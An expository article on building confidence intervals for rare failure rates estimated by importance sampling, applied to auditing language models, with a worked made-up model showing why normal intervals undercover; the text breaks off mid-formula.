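# Confidence intervals for failure rates estimated by importance sampling

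## Estimating a rare failure rate from weighted samples

Importance sampling estimates how often an event happens under one probability distribution by drawing cases from another. It is used mainly for rare events. The analyst draws from a distribution in which the event is common, then gives each occurrence a smaller weight to correct for its being drawn too often. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces this use to work on nuclear shielding in 1950, and Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, lists insurance company failures and electrical blackouts among its applications. Researchers have recently applied the method to language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, to measure failures that ordinary testing almost never finds. The estimate needs a confidence interval, a range that should contain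 the true rate. Weighting lets the method work with fewer samples, but it can also make the interval wrong.

The failure rate, μ, is the probability that a system fails on a case drawn from the target distribution, P. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates estimating this probability from falsification, the search for any one case that makes a system fail. For example, finding a single prompt that gets a chatbot to misbehave proves that the failure is possible, but doesn't establish how often it happens.

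### Why rare failures matter, and what it costs to count them

A model with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times in a million queries, while one with 99.999% accuracy fails 10 times. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to argue that models can differ greatly in reliability even when they all score near 100% on a benchmark. The paper also cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations in 99.9441% of an internal safety benchmark. The remaining 0.0559% would mean more than 500 violations per million queries if the queries resembled the benchmark. The failure rate μ is defined for a particular query distribution P, so a rate measured on difficult safety prompts does not describe everyday traffic.

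Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that language models receive billions of queries each day. Even at one million queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens once a day on average, and any given day has about a 63% chance of at least one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extend the argument to agents, which are models that run code and handle files with little supervision. One bad run might delete a production database, and with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure would occur.

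The obvious way to measure μ is plain sampling: draw n cases from P, count the failures and divide by n. For small μ, the standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples) is close to √(μ/n). If μ is 0.00001 and the auditor wants a standard error of one tenth of that, 0.000001, then n must be about 0.00001 / 0.000001², which is ten million. Precision depends on the number of failures in the sample. Ten million draws yield about 100 failures, and that count typically varies by about 10 from one sample to the next. Owen does the same calculation for a probability of one in a billion and gets about a hundred billion draws.

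Importance sampling samples outputs from a different distribution. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead keep drawing from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget toward partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the failure.

### The weighted mean

The auditor samples from a proposal distribution Q, chosen to produce more failures than P. Each sampled case x gets a weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), so a case that is twice as likely under Q as under P has a weight of one half. The weighted failure X equals w(x) if the case failed and zero otherwise. The estimate of μ is the mean of X over the n draws.

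Write r(x) for the chance that the system fails on case x. The average value of X under Q is then

Σ Q(x) · r(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

= Σ P(x) · r(x) = μ.

Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repetitions. This requires that Q be able to produce every failure that P can. If some failing cases have Q(x) = 0, they drop out of the first sum, and the estimate falls short on average by exactly their contribution to μ. The sample can't reveal this loss, because the missing cases never appear in it. Unbiasedness also guarantees little about a single run, since an unbiased estimate can be a little too low almost every time and far too high on rare occasions.

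The weights in a sample seldom add up to n, but normalising them by dividing by their actual sum makes estimates of small probabilities worse. Hesterberg ran 2,000 simulated experiments, each using 40 draws to estimate a probability of 1% in the tail of a normal distribution. With a proposal centred on the edge of that tail, the plain weighted mean had a mean squared error of 0.068 (in squared percentage points), against 2.475 for plain sampling and 4.14 for the weighted mean with normalised weights. Normalising makes the estimate depend on the weights of the harmless cases, which the plain mean multiplies by zero. Hesterberg therefore recommends the plain mean for small probabilities.

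### Rates over inputs and rates over outputs

In some audits a case is an input. Kim and colleagues take templates of school mathematics problems, vary the names and numbers to get roughly 100,000 versions of each, and ask how often a model gets a randomly chosen version wrong. P is then a distribution over prompts. In other audits the prompt is fixed and a case is one of the model's possible outputs, which vary because language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability. Yang and colleagues estimate rates over outputs, as do Angell and colleagues.

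The difference is large in practice. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A tester who sampled only one answer per request would have classed most of those requests as safe, and one who made a careful estimate for a single request would have learned little about the other 312.

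An output's weight w is a product of ratios, one for each token, as Yang and colleagues point out, so small differences between P and Q compound. If P gives each token a probability 5% higher than Q does, the weight of a 200-token output is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### The ideal proposal

Suppose that every case either always fails or never does. The best possible proposal is then P restricted to the failures, with Q(x) = P(x)/μ for a failing case and zero for any other. Every draw fails and every weight is μ, so a single draw gives the answer with no error. Hesterberg credits the general result to Kahn and Marshall (1953). Owen calls this proposal "perfect, but unattainable". The auditor would have to know which cases fail before drawing from it, and would need μ, the number being estimated, to compute a weight.

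When an input x fails only with some probability r(x), the variance of X depends on the sum of P(x)²·r(x)/Q(x), and the proposal that minimizes this sum is proportional to P(x)·√r(x). Kim and colleagues give the ideal as proportional to P(x)·r(x), which is correct only if r(x) is always 0 or 1, but their models sometimes get the same problem right and sometimes wrong. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) should be a tenth as large for an input that fails one time in a hundred as for an input that always fails, whereas the simpler formula would make it a hundredth as large. An auditor who undersamples inputs that fail occasionally will rarely draw one of their failures, and each one drawn will carry a large weight. For failure rates over outputs, the simpler formula is correct as long as the judge of failure is consistent, because each output then has a failure probability of 0 or 1.

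### Defensive mixtures

Since the ideal is out of reach, real proposals are guesses, and a bad guess puts very little probability on some failures that P produces fairly often. Their weights are then enormous. Hesterberg's protection is the defensive mixture, which draws a fraction λ of its cases from P and the rest from the guess, Q₀:

Q(x) = λP(x) + (1 − λ)Q₀(x).

The second term cannot be negative, so Q(x) is at least λP(x) for every x. It follows that

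w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) ≤ P(x)/(λP(x)) = 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10. The mixture also satisfies the condition for unbiasedness, because Q can now produce anything P can. Even with a poor guess, the variance of the estimate for a rare failure is at most about 1/λ times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws.

Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5, and Kim and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In Hesterberg's normal-tail experiment, where the guess was already good, the protection raised the mean squared error only slightly at λ = 0.1, from 0.068 to 0.075, but raised it to 0.13 at λ = 0.5. Other versions mix in a fixed reference distribution instead of P. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) treats that case for proposals learned from data. Bounded weights rule out infinite variance, but a finite variance does not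 by itself make an estimate stable at a fixed budget, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues note in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026).

To keep the weight of a whole output from exceeding 1/λ, the auditor has to choose at random, once per output, between the original model and an unsafe version of it. With probability λ the original model writes the whole output, and otherwise the unsafe model does. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models at every token. Every output stays possible, but the 1/λ bound then applies to each token's ratio separately, so the weight of an output with T tokens can reach (1/λ)ᵀ. With λ = 0.5 and 20 tokens, that is about a million.

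### Fitting a proposal to observed failures

The guess Q₀ usually comes from a first round of data. The cross-entropy method, described by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (2005), fits a proposal to the failures found so far, draws from the new proposal and repeats. Kim and colleagues begin with equal probability for every name and number that can fill a slot in the template. They draw a batch of problems, keep the ones the model got wrong, and compute each value's share of the total weight of those failures. They then move the proposal a tenth of the way toward these shares and draw the next batch. After ten rounds they mix the resulting proposal with P. If a batch contains no failures, there is nothing to fit the next proposal to. If failure means that a score passes a threshold, the analyst can lower the threshold until some draws pass it, then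 raise it again in stages. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes these stages as a sequence of increasingly rare failure regions.

The procedure can concentrate its draws on some of the failures and miss the rest. Owen gives an example with two independent normal variables in which failure means that the larger exceeds 6, which can happen in two equally likely ways. After ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal had moved to one of the two failure regions, and the estimate was about half the true probability. The estimator was still mathematically valid because a normal proposal gives every region some probability, but draws from the other region were too rare to appear.

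Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, defend leaving out the less important regions in many problems. They argue that at realistic sample sizes a draw will almost never land in these regions, so the huge weights that inflate the variance in theory do not appear in practice. Their argument assumes that the omitted regions contribute almost nothing to μ, and they warn of underestimation. An auditor of a language model has no comparable theory of how failures are distributed, so cannot assume that the unseen regions are negligible.

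### Terms for describing an interval

A **confidence interval** is a range that the auditor computes from the sample, using a fixed rule designed so that the range contains the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples. For example, the auditor might report an estimate of 0.0006 with an interval from 0.0005 to 0.0007.

The **nominal level** is the stated share of intervals that should contain μ over repeated samples. If 1,000 auditors each took a fresh sample and computed a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals should contain μ.

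**Coverage** is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains μ. If only 880 of those 1,000 intervals contained it, the coverage would be 88%, whatever their nominal level. A sample set is one run of n draws, with its estimate and interval. Kim and colleagues, for instance, drew 100 sample sets to check intervals with a nominal level of 99%.

The **relative standard error** (RSE) is the standard error divided by the estimate. An estimate of 0.0006 with a standard error of 0.00006 has an RSE of 10%. A small absolute error means little for a rate this low, since an estimate of zero would be off by only 0.0006. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also judges its estimates by the width of the interval relative to the estimated value. Bai and colleagues use "relative error" for the same ratio for a single draw. Under plain sampling, it equals √((1 − μ)/μ), or about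 316 when μ is 0.00001. Dividing this by the square root of the number of draws, here ten million, gives the 10% of the earlier example.

### A made-up model with known failure rates

Auditors never know μ, so they cannot tell from one sample whether an interval is right. An invented model gets around this. Suppose that a small set of inputs, the trigger region A, has probability 0.001 under P, and that the model fails on half of the cases drawn from it. Everywhere else it fails once in 10,000. Then

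μ = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0005999.

The auditor has found region A and suspects that most failures lie there. The proposal draws 90% of its cases from P restricted to A and 10% from P itself, so λ = 0.1. Inside A, Q(x) = (0.9/0.001 + 0.1) × P(x) = 900.1 × P(x), so the weight is 1/900.1. Outside A, cases come only from the defensive 10%, so Q(x) = 0.1 × P(x) and the weight is 10, the largest the bound allows.

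| | Region A | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases under P | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Chance of failure | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Contribution to μ | 0.0005 | 0.0000999 |
| Share of cases under Q | 0.9001 | 0.0999 |
| Weight | about 0.00111 | 10 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 draws from Q | about 4,500 | about 0.1 |

The weighted mean is unbiased here. Its expected value is the sum of two terms, 0.9001 × 0.5 / 900.1 = 0.0005 and 0.0999 × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.0000999, which equals the true rate of about 0.0006. Without the defensive share, the second term would vanish and the estimate would average 0.0005, about 17% too low.

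Drawing nine cases in ten from A is far from the best split, even though five failures in six come from there. If an auditor knew both failure rates and could choose only how to divide the draws between A and the rest, the square-root rule would allocate about 7% of them to A. Half the draws in A fail, so a few hundred are enough to estimate that part of μ well. The other sixth of failures are diffuse, meaning they are scattered outside the region that the proposal was built to sample, and finding them takes nearly all the draws.

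Under the 90% proposal, a failure outside A occurs about once in 100,000 draws, and each one adds as much to the estimate as 9,001 failures inside A. About nine in ten samples of 10,000 draws contain no such failure. The estimates from those samples cluster tightly around 0.0005, so a narrow confidence interval can miss the true rate.

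## The standard error and the normal interval

The usual way to put a confidence interval on a weighted estimate is to treat the n weighted failures X₁, …, Xₙ as ordinary numbers and work out how much their mean would vary from one sample to the next. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the mean, μ̂ = ΣXᵢ / n. This is the estimate of μ.
2. Take the sample variance, s² = Σ(Xᵢ − μ̂)² / (n − 1).
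3. Divide its square root by √n to get the standard error, SE = s/√n.
4. Report μ̂ ± z × SE, where z is 1.96 for a nominal level of 95% and 2.58 for 99%.

The sums run over all n draws, including the harmless ones, for which X is zero. Computing the variance from the failures alone would give the wrong answer. For example, if every failure had the same weight, the variance would come out as zero.

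The interval is called normal because, by the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent draws from a distribution with finite variance is approximately normal. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. A defensive mixture guarantees that the variance is finite. The number of draws needed for a good approximation depends on X. When a few rare draws carry most of the total weight, the interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time.

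### A typical run of the made-up model

In a typical run of 10,000 draws from the made-up model, no failure falls outside region A. Suppose 4,500 failures fall inside it, almost exactly the expected number. Each failure has X = 1/900.1, or about 0.001111, and the other 5,500 draws have X = 0.

- The estimate is 4,500 × 0.001111 / 10,000 = 0.0005.
- The mean of X² is 0.45 × 0.001111², or about 0.000000555. Subtracting the square of the estimate, 0.00000025, leaves a variance of about 0.000000305, so s is about 0.00055.
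- The standard error is 0.00055/100 = 0.0000055, and the RSE is 1.1%.
- The 95% interval is 0.0005 ± 1.96 × 0.0000055, or about 0.00049 to 0.00051.

When all the failures have the same weight, that weight cancels out of the RSE, leaving √((1 − 0.45)/(0.45 × 10,000)), which is again 1.1%. The relative precision therefore depends only on how many draws failed and how many didn't.

### The log scale

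The normal interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate. A failure rate can't be negative, but the lower limit of a 95% interval is below zero if the RSE is above 51%. About 9% of samples from the made-up model contain exactly one failure outside A. That failure has a weight of 10, so it adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, raising it to 0.0015. The standard error rises to 0.001, so the normal interval runs from −0.0005 to 0.0035.

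An interval for the logarithm of μ avoids this. By the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near the estimate, the standard error of log μ̂ is approximately SE/μ̂, the RSE. Converting back from logarithms gives

μ̂ × exp(−z × RSE) to μ̂ × exp(z × RSE).

Both limits are positive, and they differ from the estimate by the same factor. For the sample with one failure outside A, the factor is exp(1.96 × 0.667), or about 3.7, and the interval is 0.0004 to 0.0055. For the typical run, the factor is 1.02 and the interval agrees with the normal interval to three significant figures. The two methods differ noticeably only when the RSE is large. The log-scale interval does not exist for a sample without failures, because zero has no logarithm.

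### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Sometimes the auditor knows the weights only up to a constant factor. Suppose that the target distribution is a model's outputs, restricted to those that pass a content filter. The auditor can compute the probability that the model writes a given output, but P(x) is that number divided by the model's overall chance of passing the filter, which is unknown. All the weights are then wrong by the same factor. The self-normalised estimate cancels it:

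μ̃ = ΣXᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Self-normalization is unnecessary when the auditor can compute P and Q exactly, as for the unfiltered outputs of a model whose token probabilities are available. Hesterberg's experiment showed that it can make the estimate of a small probability much worse. It also imposes a stricter condition on the proposal Q, which, as Owen points out, must be able to produce every case that P can, including the harmless ones, because the denominator has to represent the whole of P.

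The delta method gives the standard error as

SE(μ̃) ≈ √(Σ(Xᵢ − μ̃wᵢ)²) / Σwᵢ.

A harmless draw has X = 0 but still adds (μ̃wᵢ)² to the sum, so harmless draws with large weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose the typical run has 9,001 draws in A and 999 outside it. The weights then add to exactly 10,000, so μ̃ equals μ̂. The 4,500 failures contribute about 0.0055 to the sum under the square root, and the harmless draws outside A contribute 0.025. The standard error is 0.0000175 and the RSE is 3.5%, about three times that of the plain weighted mean. The extra error arises because the number of draws outside A typically varies by 30 between samples, which changes the sum of the weights by 3%.

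For a rare failure, even the best proposal can't bring the RSE of the self-normalised estimate much below 2/√n, which is 2% with 10,000 draws. This follows from Owen's lower bound on the variance. Owen notes that the best proposal for this estimate draws failures half the time. The plain weighted mean has no such lower limit on its RSE.

The self-normalised estimate is also slightly biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. According to Vehtari (2022), the bias is of order 1/n, so it shrinks faster than the standard error, which is of order 1/√n. In the made-up model, the approximate bias is 0.08% of μ at 10,000 draws and 8% at 100 draws.

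### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarise a set of weights by its effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The effective sample size nₑ equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. It is usually interpreted as the number of draws from P that would be as informative as the weighted sample. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) estimate that thousands of publications use it and argue that it is a poor approximation to what it is supposed to measure.

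For the typical run, nₑ is 10,000²/99,900, or about 1,001. A plain sample of 1,001 cases would contain 0.6 failures on average, whereas this run contains 4,500. The weights in A are so small that they hardly affect either sum, so nₑ is roughly the number of draws outside A.

The formula would be right if the weights were fixed in advance and unrelated to which cases fail. Importance sampling deliberately connects the two by giving small weights to the cases most likely to fail. Elvira and colleagues trace the problem to the derivation, which drops a possibly large remainder term and produces an expression that doesn't involve the quantity being estimated. As a result, nₑ is the same for every quantity, even though the same weights can work very well for one and very badly for another. It also can't exceed n, although importance sampling is meant to do better than n plain draws.

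In Owen's example of a software project, nₑ greatly understates the precision of the estimate. He estimated the probability that ten tasks with random durations, some of which have to wait for others, would take more than 70 days in total. His 200,000 draws gave an nₑ of 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than under plain sampling, so the sample was worth about 240 million plain draws. A very low nₑ can still be a useful warning. In his first attempt, which made every task four times as long on average, nₑ was 4.9 out of 10,000 draws and one draw had 43% of the total weight.

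Some analysts compute the same ratio from the failing cases only, as (ΣXᵢ)²/ΣXᵢ². Call it n_f. It is the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same relative precision, and it is tied to the RSE by

RSE² ≈ 1/n_f − 1/n.

For the typical run, n_f is 4,500. In the sample with one extra failure outside A, it is 2.25, because that failure accounts for two thirds of the estimate. n_f is therefore a good check on whether a few failures dominate the result, but it is the RSE in another form. It does not measure how well the sample represents P, and failures the sample missed do not affect it.

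### What counts as an independent draw

Dividing s by √n assumes n independent draws. Many evaluations break this assumption, for example by generating several outputs from each prompt. If a prompt makes the model fail every time, we learn no more about other prompts from ten of its outputs than from one. Treating the ten outputs as independent draws makes the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

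The remedy is a clustered standard error, which leaves the estimate unchanged. With m independently drawn prompts and k outputs for each, the auditor averages the k weighted failures for each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of the m averages by √m. When the clusters differ in size, the auditor sums the differences X − μ̂ within each cluster to get a total Rⱼ, and the standard error is approximately √(ΣRⱼ²)/n.

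The effect of clustering depends on how similar the outputs from one prompt are. If ρ is the correlation between the weighted failures of two outputs from the same prompt, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Suppose that an auditor of the made-up model, which fails on half of the cases drawn from A, draws 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000 and generates ten outputs from each. If half of the prompts in A always cause a failure and the rest never do, the clustered RSE is 3.5%. If every prompt in A causes a failure half the time, the clustered RSE is 1.5%. This is still above the 1.1% that the unclustered formula gives, because either all ten outputs come from a prompt in A or none do.

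*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language model evaluations, credits Miller with working out clustered standard errors for this setting in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). It cites Miller's finding that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the standard errors usually published.

The right cluster depends on the population that the failure rate describes. When Kim and colleagues estimate the failure rate on a single mathematics template, each independently drawn version of the problem counts as a separate observation. For the failure rate on school mathematics in general, the versions of each template form a cluster, and the number of templates determines the precision. A thousand versions of each of ten templates then count as only ten observations, and a standard error based on ten observations is uncertain. Analysts usually adjust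 for this by taking the multiplier from the t distribution, which raises it from 1.96 to 2.26 for ten clusters.

Auditors who refit the proposal between rounds face a related problem when they combine the results. The textbook method weights each round's estimate by the inverse of its variance, but Owen warns against using estimated variances because they are typically correlated with the estimates. A round that happens to miss the failures with large importance weights gives too low an estimate and too small a standard error, so it would get more weight than the other rounds. Owen recommends weighting round k by √k regardless of the data. If the true variance of round k is proportional to k^(−y) for some y between 0 and 1, the combined estimate's variance is at most 12.5% above that of the best possible weights.

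### Intervals for plain sampling

Plain sampling is the natural baseline for weighted intervals because its statistics are much simpler. Every weight is 1, so the data reduce to a count of k failures in n draws, and k follows a binomial distribution. The estimated failure rate is p̂ = k/n, and there are three standard intervals for the true rate.

With weights of 1, the **normal interval** described above becomes p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). At the 95% level, its lower limit is negative whenever k is 1, 2 or 3.

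The **Wilson interval** uses the same approximation but doesn't plug the estimate into the standard error. It consists of every rate p for which p̂ lies within z × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving for p gives the limits

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The **Clopper–Pearson interval**, also called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. At the 95% level, its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have a probability of 2.5%.

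Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, compared these intervals for very small probabilities. They call an interval valid if its coverage never falls below the nominal level, and conservative if its coverage is above it. They set the true rate to one in a million, chose n to give between 5 and 100 expected failures, and simulated 100,000 samples for each n. The table gives the coverage they found for 95% intervals. It also gives the intervals for 6 failures and for no failures in 10,000 draws. Six failures is about what plain sampling would find in the made-up model.

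| | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 5 expected failures | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| Coverage, 10 expected failures | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Coverage, 30 expected failures | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Coverage, 100 expected failures | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Interval for 6 failures in 10,000 | 0.00012 to 0.00108 | 0.00028 to 0.00131 | 0.00022 to 0.00131 |
| Interval for 0 failures in 10,000 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.00038 | 0 to 0.00037 |

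When the normal interval misses the true failure rate, it mostly falls below it. With 5 expected failures, about 12.5% of samples contain two or fewer, and the upper limit computed from two failures corresponds to only 4.8 expected failures. The Wilson interval does much better, although its coverage sometimes falls slightly below 95%. Only the Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage. It is necessarily conservative, because counts are whole numbers and the tail probabilities rarely add up to exactly 5%. Bai and Lam recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval when the nominal level has to be guaranteed, and the Wilson interval otherwise.

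They also derived two new intervals from general probability inequalities. Both are valid but too wide to recommend, with coverage above 99% in every simulation. Their value is theoretical, because they help justify the normal upper limit when there are enough failures. The upper limit of one differs from the normal interval's by an amount of order 1/n, which becomes small compared with the width of the interval as failures accumulate, so the normal upper limit is then not far from a valid one.

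It is harder to tell when there are enough failures for the normal interval to be reliable. An auditor who sees 30 failures may infer that the expected number is around 30 and that the interval is safe, but Bai and Lam point out that this inference relies on the same kind of approximation as the interval itself. The auditor can avoid this problem by sampling until a fixed number of failures has appeared. In Bai and Lam's simulations of this design, the normal interval had 95.7% coverage even when sampling stopped at 5 failures, while coverage of the Wilson interval, with its formula unchanged, fell to 92.5%. The Clopper–Pearson method needs a different formula here because the number of draws is random and the number of failures is fixed.

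When μ is small, samples without any failures are common. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the normal interval is a single point at zero, which is useless. An exact calculation still works. The chance of no failures in n plain draws is (1 − μ)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives μ ≈ 3.00/n. By this "rule of three", an auditor who sees no failures in n plain draws can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.7/n, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for an error on that side. To support a claim that fewer than one case in 100,000 fails, an auditor needs 300,000 plain draws without a failure.

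The rule of three applies only to draws from P. If n draws from a proposal Q contain no failures, the failure rate can still be well above 3/n, because Q may rarely produce the cases that fail. In the made-up model, a single failure outside A adds 10/n to the estimate.

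## Why the normal interval can miss the true rate

A typical run of the made-up model gives a 95% interval of 0.00049 to 0.00051, which excludes the true rate of 0.0006. How often this happens depends almost entirely on whether a run contains a failure outside region A. A draw lands outside A with probability 0.0999 and then fails with probability 0.0001, so it is a failure outside A with probability 0.00000999. The chance that 10,000 draws contain none is

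(1 − 0.00000999)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.0999) ≈ 0.905.

Each such failure adds 0.001 to the estimate. With k of them, the standard error is about 0.001 × √k, because they contribute much more variation than region A does.

| Failures outside A | Share of runs | Typical estimate | Typical 95% interval | Contains 0.0006? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0.0005 | 0.00049 to 0.00051 | no |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.0015 | −0.0005 to 0.0035 | yes |
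| 2 | 0.45% | 0.0025 | −0.0003 to 0.0053 | yes |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.0035 | 0.0001 to 0.0069 | yes |

Adding the last three rows gives a coverage of 9.5% for a nominal 95% interval. If a run has no failure outside A, chance variation inside A can't raise its upper limit to 0.0006. That would take about 5,300 failures inside A, where the count averages 4,500 with a standard deviation of 50.

Raising the nominal level to 99% hardly helps, because the typical estimate is 18 standard errors below the true rate and the multiplier only rises from 1.96 to 2.58. The log-scale interval has slightly lower coverage than the normal one, at 9.0%, because its lower limit for a run with two failures outside A is 0.0008.

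Coverage improves slowly with more draws. With 100,000 draws, a run contains one failure outside A on average, 37% of runs contain none, and coverage is 63%. With a million draws, the average is ten and coverage is 92.6%. Bai and Lam found the same coverage for the normal interval under plain sampling with ten expected failures. Region A adds so little uncertainty that coverage depends almost entirely on the number of failures outside it.

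### Why the estimate and its standard error are too low together

The weighted failure X is 0, 0.00111 or 10 here. The value 10 occurs on average once in 100,000 draws and accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance. The true standard deviation of the estimate over repeated runs is 0.000316, or 53% of μ. Nine runs in ten contain no 10s, so the RSE computed from them is 1.1%.

Statisticians measure this lopsidedness with skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a normal distribution and 316 for X. Averaging n independent draws divides the skewness by √n, so the estimate from 10,000 draws still has a skewness of 3.2, and its distribution is far from normal.

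Skewness also makes the standard error correlate with the estimate. For draws from a normal distribution, the sample mean and the sample variance are independent, so a low estimate is no more likely than a high one to come with a standard error that is too small. In general, their correlation in large samples is the skewness divided by √(κ − 1), where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation divided by the square of the variance. In the made-up model the correlation is above 0.999, so a run with a low estimate gets a narrow interval, while a run with a high estimate gets an interval wide enough to include the true rate. Nearly all the misses are therefore underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error in a safety audit.

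The interval from a typical run is a good 95% interval for 0.0005, the probability of a failure inside A. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, prove a general version of this for sums of many independent random steps. When the sample is too small for the proposal, the estimate settles near the probability of a smaller event contained in the failure event, and the sample variance can still look fine. They warn that an analyst who keeps sampling until the RSE falls below a target may stop too early. In the made-up model, an auditor with a 5% target would usually stop after about 490 draws, with a 0.5% chance of having seen a failure outside A by then.

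### Missing regions, huge variance and infinite variance

If the auditor drops the defensive share, no draw leaves A and the estimate averages 0.0005 regardless of the number of draws. The central limit theorem still holds, but the estimates are centred on 0.0005 instead of the true rate. More draws narrow the interval around this wrong value, so coverage falls from 46% with 100 draws to practically zero with 1,000. The auditor can fix this only by changing the proposal.

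With the defensive share restored, the variance is finite but very large compared with μ². The interval's coverage will eventually reach its nominal level, but that may take a very large number of samples. The same problem arises for language models when the auditor blends the original and unsafe models at every token. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the variance is finite as long as Q can produce every failure, but it can still be extremely large.

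Infinite variance requires an unlimited range of weights. For example, suppose that a quantity has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and that failure means exceeding a high threshold c. The auditor samples only failures, drawing the excess y over c from an exponential distribution with mean 0.4. The true excess has mean 1, so the proposal stays too close to the threshold. Each draw then has

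X/μ = 0.4 × e^(1.5y),

which averages exactly 1, while the average of its square is infinite. Every draw is a failure and the estimate is unbiased, and yet the sample standard deviation never settles, because it grows without limit as larger excesses appear. The usual central limit theorem doesn't apply, so even an enormous sample gives no assurance of 95% coverage.

### What a reliable standard error requires

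Theorists usually judge a proposal by how the spread of X compares with μ over a sequence of problems in which failures become rarer and μ shrinks toward zero.

A method has **bounded relative error** if the standard deviation of X divided by μ stays below some fixed limit throughout the sequence. The number of draws needed for a given RSE then stays bounded too, however rare failures become. Plain sampling does not have this property, because its ratio is about 1/√μ, which grows without limit as μ shrinks.

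**Logarithmic efficiency** is a weaker property that lets the ratio E[X²]/μ² grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/μ. Formally, log E[X²] / log μ must tend to 2 as μ tends to 0, which is its value when E[X²] = μ². In queueing and finance, the best available methods often have only this property.

Both properties concern the true variance, which the auditor doesn't know. L’Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, point out that a practical interval uses a variance estimated from the same draws, and that this is often harder to estimate than the mean. The sample variance s² is itself an average, roughly of squared deviations, so its own variance depends on fourth powers. Its relative error is about

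√((κ − 1)/n).

The kurtosis κ is about 100,000 in the made-up model, so the relative error of s² with 10,000 draws is 316%. Reducing it to 10% would take ten million draws.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues say that a method has a bounded relative moment of order k if E[Xᵏ]/μᵏ stays bounded as failures become rarer. For k = 2, this is equivalent to bounded relative error. They argue that a trustworthy interval typically requires a bounded relative moment of order slightly above 2. Comparing the efficiency of two methods by their sample variances may take a huge number of runs unless the relative moment of order 4 is bounded too. They prove that, for a standard model of highly reliable machines and a widely used class of proposals, the property becomes strictly stronger as k increases, so a method can have bounded relative error and still give unreliable standard errors.

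The normal interval can still miss the true rate when the sampler uses a defensive mixture. The mixture keeps every moment finite, but in the worst case E[X²]/μ² still rises in proportion to 1/μ, as it does under plain sampling.

### How many draws the estimate needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in fairly general settings, the required n is approximately e^D. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one. For a failure rate, D is the average of log(w/μ) over failures as they occur under P.

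This average is easy to compute for the made-up model:

- Five failures in six occur in A, where w/μ is 1.85 and its logarithm is 0.62.
- One failure in six occurs elsewhere, where w/μ is about 16,670 and its logarithm is 9.72.
- The average is D = 2.13, so e^D is about 8.

Eight draws are obviously not enough. The short form of the result works when log(w/μ) is nearly the same for most failures, and here it takes two very different values. The full theorem, as Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, allows for this. With n = e^(D+t) draws, the average relative error of the estimate is at most

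e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(log(w/μ) > D + t/2),

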